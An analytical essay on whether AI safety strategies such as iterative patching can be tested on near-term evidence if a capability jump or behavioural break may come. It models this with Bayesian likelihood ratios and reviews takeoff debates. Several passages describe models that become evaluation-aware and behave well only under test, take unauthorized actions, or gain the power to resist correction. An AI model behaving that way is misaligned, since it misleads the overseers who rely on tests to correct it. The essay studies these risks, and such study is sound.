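# Discontinuity arguments against testing AI strategy on near-term evidence

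## What it means to test an AI strategy early

AI strategy is the study of what people should do now about AI that does not yet exist. It mainly concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Strategic claims are about which actions now would make the arrival of transformative AI go better or worse. Examples are that governments should license the largest training runs and that companies should share their safety methods. Legislators, funders and AI companies already act on such claims, so it matters whether anyone can test them before transformative AI arrives. One way to test a claim is to work out what it implies for the next few years and see whether that happens.

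Discontinuity arguments are reasons to think that testing an AI strategy on near-term evidence fails. People who make them expect a jump in capability, or a move into new conditions, that will make current observations uninformative about what happens later. Defenders of the continuity view expect slightly weaker systems to precede the strong ones, so they treat present trends and failures as informative.

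### Where feedback could come from

The outcome that would settle a strategic claim happens once, late, and perhaps when nobody can use the answer, which puts forecasters in a bad position. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on earlier research which found that experts' performance depends mostly on the nature of the task and drops steeply when feedback comes late or never. Predictions of when AI would arrive looked about as poor as that research would suggest. Of the 95 timeline predictions in a database covering 1950 to 2012, over a third put AI 15 to 25 years after the year of writing. Leaving aside dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. Credentials did not make up for the missing feedback. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field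 its name, included people who had built computers and programming languages, but their plan for a summer's progress was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, was right about much of what would prove hard.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend tying general predictions to near-term evidence where possible. Near-term evidence is whatever people can observe before transformative AI exists, including trends, experiments, incidents and resolved forecasts. An intermediate claim is a prediction derived from a strategic claim that people can check within a few years. Deriving one usually means losing part of the original claim. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a true statement that a formal system cannot prove from within). Nobody can test that directly, so Armstrong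 and colleagues use the intuition behind it to derive the much weaker prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They warn that an argument's author may disown the version that others derive from it.

Under a patching strategy, for example, a developer releases a model, finds faults in it, repairs them and carries the repairs into the next model. The strategic claim is that doing this with each released model will keep AI safe through transformative AI. The intermediate claim is that serious unauthorized actions found by outside evaluators will become rarer over the next three model generations. An unauthorized action is something a model does that its operators did not permit, such as entering a computer system outside its assigned task.

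The test then is to derive a prediction from the claim, check whether it came true, and update one's confidence in the patching strategy. Deriving the prediction requires further assumptions, for instance that repairs survive in the successor model and that each generation brings fewer new faults than its makers removed from the last. Checking it requires definitions that everyone fixes in advance, including what counts as serious. Incidents per thousand hours of testing would be a better measure than a raw total, which would rise merely because evaluators worked longer.

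How much a test result should change confidence in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a fall in incidents is 80 per cent likely if patching will work to the end, and 40 per cent likely if it will not. The ratio is 2, which is modest support. It would be lower if models that will later prove dangerous also tend to look better and better under test. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on transfer, the degree to which a finding about weaker systems holds for stronger ones. A question's value of information is how much its answer is expected to change a forecast of something else. A question about next year's chip prices might resolve quickly and clearly but still be nearly useless here, because its value of information is low.

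### Four changes that share a name

A *jump in level* is a step well above the earlier trend. For example, a developer might use a hundred times the usual computation on one training run and get a model years ahead of schedule. Capability would then jump when plotted against time. But if capability and fault rates still depended on computation as they did before, anyone who had measured that dependence could have used this early evidence to roughly predict both for the new model.

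With a *lasting change in growth rate*, by contrast, the new pace continues. The usual proposed cause is a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI then improves it further. Whether a speed-up counts as a change in the trend depends on which trend it is compared with. World output over ten thousand years roughly fits a single hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, but the industrial revolution looks like an explosion compared with a straight line drawn through the centuries before it. Used strictly, "discontinuity" covers only a jump in level and a lasting change in growth rate.

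A *change in the relations between variables* can end a regime, a period in which those relations stay stable, while every measured curve stays smooth. Suppose that models improve by the same amount each generation and that incidents under test fall steadily. At some point the models acquire evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are being tested, and begin to behave well only under test. The incident curve keeps falling smoothly, but it no longer tracks what the models do elsewhere. This is a break, an event after which a near-term result is no longer evidence about the later outcome, whether or not any measured curve jumps.

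The post *takes on takeoff* argues that two jumps in AI behaviour that look similar can differ in how many earlier findings still hold afterwards. At some scale, a network's internal structure might change, and with it the way the network generalises, so that old trends stop holding. Or the network might cross a threshold in something it already had. Its behaviour would change a lot and some safety methods would fail, but its structure would stay much the same, and researchers might find properties that hold on both sides of the threshold. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell which had happened.

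The last is a *point after which nobody can undo errors*. The relevant threshold in this debate is a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI or a group of AIs could take over if it tried. The first critical try is the first occasion on which a failure of alignment could not be undone. Alignment here means getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, which is roughly how the *Resources for Chapter 10* of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put it. Irreversibility does not by itself make earlier evidence irrelevant, because incident rates measured beforehand could still predict the later rate well. But the patching strategy depends on there being a next version to repair, so one fault left over at the wrong moment would be enough to defeat it, even if the intermediate claim had come true and the trend had continued exactly as predicted.

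None of the four is the same as speed. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and it can be both continuous and very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares this to Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ little in height but you still wouldn't want to ski down. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Speed leaves less time to test strategies and act on the results. Three model generations might pass in months, though the results would still apply. A break can make results irrelevant even if there are years in which to collect them.

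### From the 2008 debate to the present positions

The dispute took its modern shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly ("foom"). The posts were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make anyone believe such a plan. His nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools for building better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system but did not displace its competitors. Hanson argued that this was because effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.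 Yudkowsky thought the important factor was how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and that Engelbart's case lacked that speed. He expected self-improving AI to make the present a poor guide to the future. Hanson later wrote a post called "Test Near, Apply Far", a title that could summarize the whole method of intermediate claims.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), now emphasize the gap between Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and After, when it could succeed if it tried, so alignment must already work. A text of theirs, reproduced in the comments under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares safety testing to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople can still beat him up, to learn how he would behave as the real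 dictator of a country. They grant that a good enough theory of cognition could make results from one setting apply to the other, but they think nobody has one. The argument does not require a jump in capability. As the first commenter under the post wrote, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." On this view, a fall in unauthorized actions is weak evidence about the patching strategy, because the models under test were never able to kill everyone or resist correction.

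Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) state the opposite view most sharply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they also report that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. They see a long continuum between powerless agents and agents that could easily take over, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it is hard to shut off but unable to conquer anybody. They argue that AIs will pass through that middle and that people will observe and correct problems there, much as OpenAI made its models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by deploying them and patching what went wrong. This is close to the patching strategy. They also call a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* similarly calls the binary picture anti-empirical, and expects more accidents and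 harmful outcomes well before any AI could destroy the world. This complaint is a good objection to claims of near-certainty, but it does not show that the gap is absent. A claim about an unrepeatable event can be true and hard to test, and the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 lies entirely on the Before side.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects progress to be extremely fast by the time AI reaches human level, as Yudkowsky does. But unlike him, he expects AI that is merely very powerful to have changed the world a great deal before then. For example, he thinks AI that brings 50 per cent economic growth will come before AI that brings 100 per cent, probably by some years. If he is right, near-term evidence should get better as transformative AI approaches, and nobody can yet run the most useful tests of the patching strategy.

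*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. It illustrates the pace by imagining the last century at ten times the speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. It also argues that some preparations, such as agreements to share power afterwards or the reform of slow institutions, are feasible only if people begin before the explosion. This claim is about the lasting effects of actions, not about what evidence is available now. An agreement signed today might matter enormously in the accelerated decade even if no current test could show whether it would hold.

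Other positions depend on how confident one can be. A commenter quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* thinks the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares is perhaps plausible without a radical discontinuity, but sees no argument that would make it certain. Another commenter, writing under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, doubts that present safety plans will work on much stronger systems. Near-zero failure rates on safety tasks already within models' abilities would substantially change this commenter's expectations, but probably not their overall view. It seems coherent to treat the patching example the same way. Someone who expects a break, but is not sure it will come, can still give a falling incident rate some weight.

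## How the chance of a break weakens evidence

Someone who is unsure whether a break is coming can put that uncertainty into the likelihood ratio. The model here is only an illustration, with invented numbers. H is the claim that the patching strategy will work, and E is the predicted fall in serious unauthorized actions. The probability that a break will come between the result and the outcome is d, and for now it is the same whether or not H is true. If no break comes, E is more likely when H is true than when it is false. If a break does come, E has the same probability, e, either way. The likelihood ratio is then

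[(1 − d) × P(E|H) + d × e] / [(1 − d) × P(E|not-H) + d × e]

Suppose that without a break, incidents are 80 per cent likely to fall if patching will work and 20 per cent likely to fall if it won't. If a break is coming, a fall is 50 per cent likely either way, so e is 0.5. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident in patching and sees incidents fall should become 80 per cent confident if d, the chance of a break, is zero. If d is 0.5, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.9, and confidence rises only to 65 per cent. If d is 0.9, the ratio is about 1.1 and confidence rises only to 53 per cent.

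With these numbers, each increase of 0.1 in d lowers the final confidence by three points. The good news moves confidence by less than five points only when d is above about 0.83. A moderate d therefore weakens the evidence, but the discontinuity argument needs a high d to make it nearly worthless. Anyone who uses a d of 0.9 to dismiss a falling incident rate also can't treat a rising one as vindication, because with e at 0.5 the bad news would lower their confidence only from 50 to 47 per cent.

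Philosophers of science have studied nearly the same problem. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) asked how much the reports of an instrument that may not work support a hypothesis. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. Their formula is the one above, with a break in place of the unreliable instrument. In their example, the instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and a positive report raises confidence from 1/2 to 5/8.

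The conclusion about moderate values of d needs qualifying when a decision requires near-certainty. In *Probing the improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out that a probability estimate is suspect if the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is much larger than the estimate. Their test case was the calculated risk of a catastrophe at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Similarly, suppose that years of testing made it certain that patching would work if no break came, but left the chance of success at 50 per cent if one did. With d at 0.1, overall confidence would be 95 per cent. That might be enough for a decision about research funding, but a regulator who required 99.9 per cent before allowing a release could not reach it through more testing unless that testing also lowered d.

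### Good news and bad news

The value of e should probably be above 0.5, because many people who expect a break also expect weak systems to look safe beforehand, whatever happens later. They might put e at 0.8, which makes incidents as likely to fall when a break is coming as when patching works. If d is 0.5, good news then favours patching by 0.8 to 0.5, a ratio of 1.6, and bad news counts against it by 0.5 to 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. The table gives the resulting confidence in patching, in per cent, for someone who starts at 50.

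| Chance of a break (d) | Good news, e = 0.5 | Bad news, e = 0.5 | Good news, e = 0.8 | Bad news, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 35 | 62 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 47 | 52 | 43 |

The asymmetry arises because the result also bears on whether a break is coming. If weak systems nearly always look safe before a break, a rise in incidents is more probable in a world without one, where incident rates do say something about the outcome. In the example, bad news cuts the probability of a break from 50 to 29 per cent, and good news raises it to 62. (These match the figures for patching only because of the numbers chosen.)

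People still shouldn't expect to grow more pessimistic as they test, because good news is also more likely here, with a probability of 65 per cent, and the frequent small gains exactly balance the less frequent large losses. Bad news isn't always the stronger evidence, either. If weak models are clumsy enough to cause many incidents whatever comes later, e might be 0.2, which gives good news a ratio of 2.5 and bad news a ratio of only 1.6. People who say that failures are more informative than successes are therefore making a claim about e, and they should defend it.

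A person might arrive at such numbers without thinking about breaks. For example, a one-in-three chance of a break with e at 0.8 gives a ratio of 2, the same as in the first patching example. Someone who starts from that ratio may already have discounted for a break, and discounting again would count the break twice.

### Long runs of good news

Evaluators will probably repeat the test on later models. Suppose every result is good. If the same possible break lies ahead of every test, and d is 0.5 and e is 0.8, the first good result raises confidence in patching to 62 per cent, the second to 65 and the third to 66. More good results never raise it above 67. They gradually rule out the world in which patching fails visibly, but not the one in which it fails after a break, because good results are as likely in that world as in one where patching works.

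With a higher e, further good results can lower confidence. Suppose weak systems look safe 95 per cent of the time when a break is coming. Confidence then peaks at 62 per cent after two good results and falls to 60 after four and 54 after ten, because a spotless record increasingly favours a coming break over a strategy that works most of the time. Bovens and Hartmann found this effect in their own model. When an instrument is probably unreliable, tends to give positive reports when unreliable, and checks only weak consequences of the hypothesis, a second positive report about a different consequence can reduce confidence in the hypothesis.

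In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau objects to treating unreliable sources as randomizers and models them as systematically biased. That seems closer to the AI case. If a break is coming, whatever makes one generation look safe probably makes the next look safe too, so the results are not independent. Suppose that, if a break is coming, there is an 80 per cent chance that every test gives good news and a 20 per cent chance that none does. Three good results then leave confidence at 62 per cent, about where it was after one, and ten lower it to 53 per cent.

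More tests of the same kind therefore help less than tests that different breaks would spoil. With d at 0.5 and e at 0.8, two good results under a single possible break give a ratio of about 1.9. If each test has its own independent break, the ratios multiply and give about 2.6. For example, researchers might pair an incident count with a study of what models compute internally, in the hope that whatever spoils the count leaves the study intact. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives similar advice on picking early-warning questions for forecasters: each should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the other questions. It also warns that forecasts of near-term events help only if those events are real precursors of the risk. Forecasters can also be asked directly how much the answer to a question would change their estimate.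 Independent breaks may be hard to find, though, because a large enough jump in capability could spoil both the incident count and the internal study.

### When failure and a break go together

So far d has been assumed to be the same whether or not patching works, which is doubtful because a break is one of the main ways patching could fail. Suppose a break is 20 per cent likely if patching will work and 80 per cent likely if it won't, which keeps the overall chance of a break at 50 per cent. With e at 0.8, good news now has a ratio of about 1.2, and confidence that patching will work rises only to 54 per cent.

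In the extreme case, patching fails if and only if a break comes. The ratio is then 0.8 to 0.8, which is 1, so incident counts are not evidence for or against the strategy, even though the overall chance of a break is still 50 per cent. The discontinuity argument can therefore succeed without a high d, but its defenders then have to show that nearly all failures would result from a break.

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, comes close to claiming this. He argues that humanity probably survives if people can see problems and fix them by trial and error, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where trial and error has stopped working. Fast takeoff and deceptive AI are the familiar ways this could happen, but he thinks more mundane ones are more robust. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard,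 so they let the software fail without reporting errors. In another, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as intended, but nobody asks whether it could also be used to make a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, because only decades of large-scale use could have revealed the harm.

Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see, as the executive's bonus scheme does. If he is right, patching could lower the incident rate, as its supporters hope, without making the models safer.

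His examples are good evidence that trial and error can fail quietly, but much weaker evidence about how often it does. Patching could also fail in full view, for instance because a developer saw a fault and released the model anyway to keep up with a competitor. Suppose half of all failures are like that and half involve a break, while successes never involve one. Good news then has a ratio of 1.6, the same as when d was 0.5 and did not depend on H. Much of the dispute about near-term evidence could depend on the proportion of failures that involve a break, which people rarely state.

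The link can also strengthen evidence. Bovens and Hartmann examined instruments that are more likely to be reliable if the hypothesis being tested is true. They found that, with overall reliability held fixed, such a link tends to reduce the support from a positive report if the hypothesis was already probable, and to increase it if the hypothesis was improbable. They also discuss the fear that a hypothesis and the theory used to justify trusting the instrument come from the same "deceitful family", with each lending the other undeserved support. They conclude that this fear has some basis for probable hypotheses.

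One example in AI strategy is the Google DeepMind safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) openly assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps if inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. They infer that developers can test the plan step by step as capabilities improve, and that it need only cover capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. The plan's adequacy and the reliability of its tests therefore depend partly on the same assumption. Successful tests would deserve more weight if there were independent support for continuity.

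### Evidence about the break itself

When a break is more likely if the strategy fails, learning whether a break will come also gives evidence about the strategy. With chances of 20 and 80 per cent, learning that a break will come is 4 to 1 evidence against patching, and learning that none will come is 4 to 1 evidence for it. If failure and a break were independent, neither discovery would by itself change confidence in patching, though it would change how much weight the incident counts deserve.

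One way to learn about d is calibration. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of an archaeologist who tests a dating technique on artefacts with dates chiselled into them. If the technique gets those dates right, its results on undated artefacts deserve more trust. The equivalent in AI is to check whether evaluators' findings about one generation of models still held for the next. Suppose breaks are equally likely to be common, with a 20 per cent chance at each new generation, or rare, with a 2 per cent chance. Five generations without a break raise the probability that breaks are rare from 50 to 73 per cent, and cut the chance of a break at the next generation from 11 to about 7 per cent.

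Calibration works only if the known cases resemble the unknown one. A break that comes when an AI first becomes able to take over could not have shown up among models that never had that ability. Five quiet generations are equally probable whether or not such a break lies ahead, so they give no reason to revise its probability. Shah and colleagues observe that AI progress does not appear discontinuous enough for a single step to lead from chatbots to AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think such a step would very probably bring a major problem that nobody foresaw. Their observation about progress is a reason to lower the part of d that comes from jumps in capability, but it is weaker evidence against a change in behaviour along a smooth capability curve.

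The value of d also depends on how early the test is. If the chance of a break is 5 per cent at each new generation, d is 5 per cent for a test one generation before the outcome and about 40 per cent for a test ten generations before. With e back at 0.5, good news raises confidence from 50 per cent to 78.5 per cent in the late test and to 68 per cent in the early one. People could reasonably wait for late evidence if they were sure they would have time to act on it.

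A break can also be partial. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what we can learn from weaker AIs depends on how closely the dangers of a superhuman AI resemble those of, say, an AI with twice human capabilities. It also argues that a smaller step from a safe system to an untested one is less likely to bring sudden catastrophe, though it still could. In the model, a partial break might leave a fall in incidents 60 per cent likely if patching works and 40 per cent likely if it doesn't. With d at 0.5, seeing that fall would then raise confidence that patching works to 70 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a total break.

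### Which worlds to plan for

Companies have already built their views on breaks into their release policies. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. If it arrives in one discontinuous moment, people can prepare only by practising for it and treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI took this approach when it initially withheld GPT-2 over fears of malicious use. OpenAI now holds the continuous view, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps safety. Even so, it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded,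 asks what "continuous" means and objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence rests on unproven assumptions.

Even if nobody can learn anything useful in worlds with a break, people's choices may still matter there. It would therefore be a mistake to adopt a stronger version of the continuous policy that plans only for worlds without a break. Suppose a government thinks that wrongly continuing with patching would be three times as bad as wrongly stopping. It should then continue only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that patching works. After good news, with d and e both at 0.5, its confidence is 65 per cent, so it should stop. If it ignored the worlds with a break, its confidence would be 80 per cent and it would continue. Ignoring those worlds would be harmless only if the choice made no difference in them, but stopping might matter most there. It makes more sense to set those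 worlds aside when choosing which tests to run, because a test that a break would spoil can be worth running only if the break doesn't come.

Wentworth draws the opposite lesson, that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly work on worlds where trial and error fails. A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose the chance of a break is 30 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent if there is a break and 10 per cent if there isn't. About two thirds of the total risk then comes from worlds with a break, even though those worlds are less likely.

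Still, the worlds that contain most of the risk may not be the ones where research can prevent the most. If a year of research could remove a tenth of the risk in worlds without a break, but only a fiftieth in worlds with one, the work on worlds without a break would prevent more than twice as much. Wentworth also divides worlds into those where trial and error works and those where it fails. If it can work to varying degrees, extra testing and repair would decide the outcome in some worlds in between. It is plausible that companies will fix faults that annoy customers anyway, for commercial reasons, which would leave little for additional research to do. It is less plausible that they will fix rare faults that appear only in deliberate tests.

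In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord separate the choice of research from the choice of strategy. They discuss fast takeoff, which differs from a break, but their reasoning also applies to a break. A slow takeoff would give society time to notice the danger and do perhaps hundreds of times more safety work than it had done before. Work done today would add little to that, so they advise researchers to concentrate on fast takeoff, where less help would arrive later. They think it a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a broader strategy, because the strategy may affect whether takeoff is fast. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain, which would probably be harder to understand and control. That is a reason to avoid it if takeoff will be fast, but its opacity might also slow its self-improvement, making a fast takeoff less likely.

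The choice of strategy can also affect d, the chance of a break. Releasing models in smaller steps could lower the chance of a break between any two of them. If Wentworth is right about human feedback, training away every visible fault could raise it. A developer comparing two ways of patching would therefore have to estimate d separately for each, and the one with the better incident record could easily have the higher d.

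## Sudden and gradual gains in capability

A break could come from a jump in capability. Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued for years about how likely such a jump is, mostly using examples from other technologies. AI models themselves now provide evidence too, but it is mixed.

### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build very powerful AI, somebody should therefore finish a weaker one first. He also argued that the weaker AI would be almost as useful, so he expects it to change the world first.

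Under Christiano's test for gradual takeoff, world output should double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19 per cent a year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes. Christiano calls his scenario slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with fast takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term for a transition lasting decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Christiano gives fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

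Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' historical studies, looked for times when world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The centuries after 1300 come close, because output doubled within 300 years after not doubling over the previous 1,200. He did not count this as a true instance because output had doubled during the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300.

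World output could also fail Christiano's test while AI improves smoothly. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part grows much faster, it stays too small to matter until shortly before it dominates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. After three years the AI part is still less than 6 per cent of output. World output fails the test because its first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in, before its first four-year doubling finishes at nearly five years. If the AI part only tripled each year, world output would just pass.

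Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over the essay in an online chat, where Yudkowsky rejected world output as a measure. He expected it to grow at its usual rate until an AI kills everyone, because he thought regulation limits growth more than a lack of technology does. He said people can already design a vaccine in a day and spend the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Christiano replied that some countries might refuse to build new things, but probably not the whole world. He thought a year of 10 per cent growth before any catastrophe was very likely, but conceded that it might come too late to help. Until such a year, ordinary growth hardly favours either view. They eventually found a bet they could make, on how AI would perform at a mathematics competition.

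### An hour before the critical pile

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a new technology nearly always exists first, but objects that it may exist too briefly, or do too little, to matter. Physicists at the University of Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile only an hour before they had the first critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these did not fly nearly as well.

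When a neutron splits a uranium atom in a nuclear pile, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one, so after n generations one neutron has become kⁿ neutrons. If k is 0.999, the chain reaction dies out, but if k is 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. Yudkowsky used these two values of k to argue against Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Christiano's claim could be true of the pile even if the mediocre stage lasted only a few hours.

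This proves that a smooth change in a cause can have a sudden effect, and that a precursor can come too late to serve as a warning. But measurements below the threshold can still be useful. While k is below 1, each starting neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. The reciprocal of that total falls in a straight line to zero as k approaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team measured neutrons as they added layers to the Chicago pile, and used this relation to predict when it would become critical. Measuring only useful power would have given them no warning. The example still favours Yudkowsky, less because the change was sudden than because Fermi's team knew from theory what to measure, and nobody has a theory nearly as good for AI.

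The Wright brothers' first aeroplane is weaker support for his argument. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts its top speed at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Even with the range to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Nobody flew across the Atlantic non-stop until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. The first flight suddenly showed that people could build a flying machine, but engineers had sixteen years of weaker aeroplanes to learn from before that crossing.

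Yudkowsky's most important example seems to be humans. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain machinery but have had far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. He infers that a small addition to a design can produce an enormous range of abilities. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused, whereas AI developers will look for useful abilities from the start. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzees' case to a company that forgot to have a sales department and then opened one. Yudkowsky replies that this difference between evolution and AI developers doesn't show that AI will take a smooth path. Both points seem partly right. Humans show that such an addition exists, and Christiano gives a reason to expect developers to find weaker forms of it early,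 but neither argument establishes how early.

Christiano's more general reply is that jumps mostly happen where few people have been trying, because well-funded competitors soon use up the easy improvements. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he attributes the sudden progress of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to the move from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind, and he thinks the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He also says he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. This makes his view easier to test than one based only on a list of technologies that improved smoothly.

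### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) tries to count sudden jumps in technological progress rather than add more examples for either side. The researchers collected technologies that they or others suspected of having jumped. For each, they chose measures with historical data, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, which gave them 38 trends. They expressed the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In their worked example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the previous rate in five years, so it counts as a 95-year jump.

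They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if it lay well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Ten events produced large, robust jumps. One was the first nuclear weapons, which produced a jump worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Others included the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large, robust jump.

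The 32 per cent is only a loose upper bound for similar trends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and probably ended up with far too many large jumps, since they were looking for them. The rate also depends on whether it is measured against time or against progress. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. But such jumps supplied 14 per cent of all the progress, and that might be the better guide for a technology that is expected to advance a very long way in a few years.

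Near-term evidence would still have some value even at the upper bound. If jumps were the only possible cause of a break, d could be 0.32. In the earlier example with e at 0.5, good news about patching would then raise confidence from 50 to about 70 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if there were no chance of a break. A sceptic about near-term tests needs either to explain why AI is much more likely to jump than technologies that people picked because they had jumped, or to rely on other kinds of break.

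A more serious limitation of the count is that the researchers recorded only jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. They found none in the two AI trends they examined, chess ratings and the error rates of image-recognition systems. But the best chess program in 2008 was about four years ahead of its trend. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was also a few years ahead, though that estimate rests on only two years of earlier data. Four years is longer than the time between GPT-4 and the strongest models of September 2026, so a jump far too small for AI Impacts to record could still take developers past several generations of tests.

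The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically, as the Royal Navy's ships roughly were. The choice of measure matters too. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a jump in destructive power per dollar. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

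Grace found that jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. Trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting smaller and less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. This fits Christiano's view that jumps come more easily on measures that aren't the main point of the work. Grace also found that of the fifteen trends with sharp changes in the rate of progress, fourteen had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old trend.

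Some jumps were predictable from a different trend. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic must travel very fast to get that far, so the first one was bound to beat aeroplanes by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone could plausibly have forecast this by watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes, though not by watching only the record for crossing the Atlantic.

### Abilities that seem to appear all at once

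Researchers had a similar dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their training computation rose by several orders of magnitude, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did clearly better. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, tests on one model would give no warning of them in the next.

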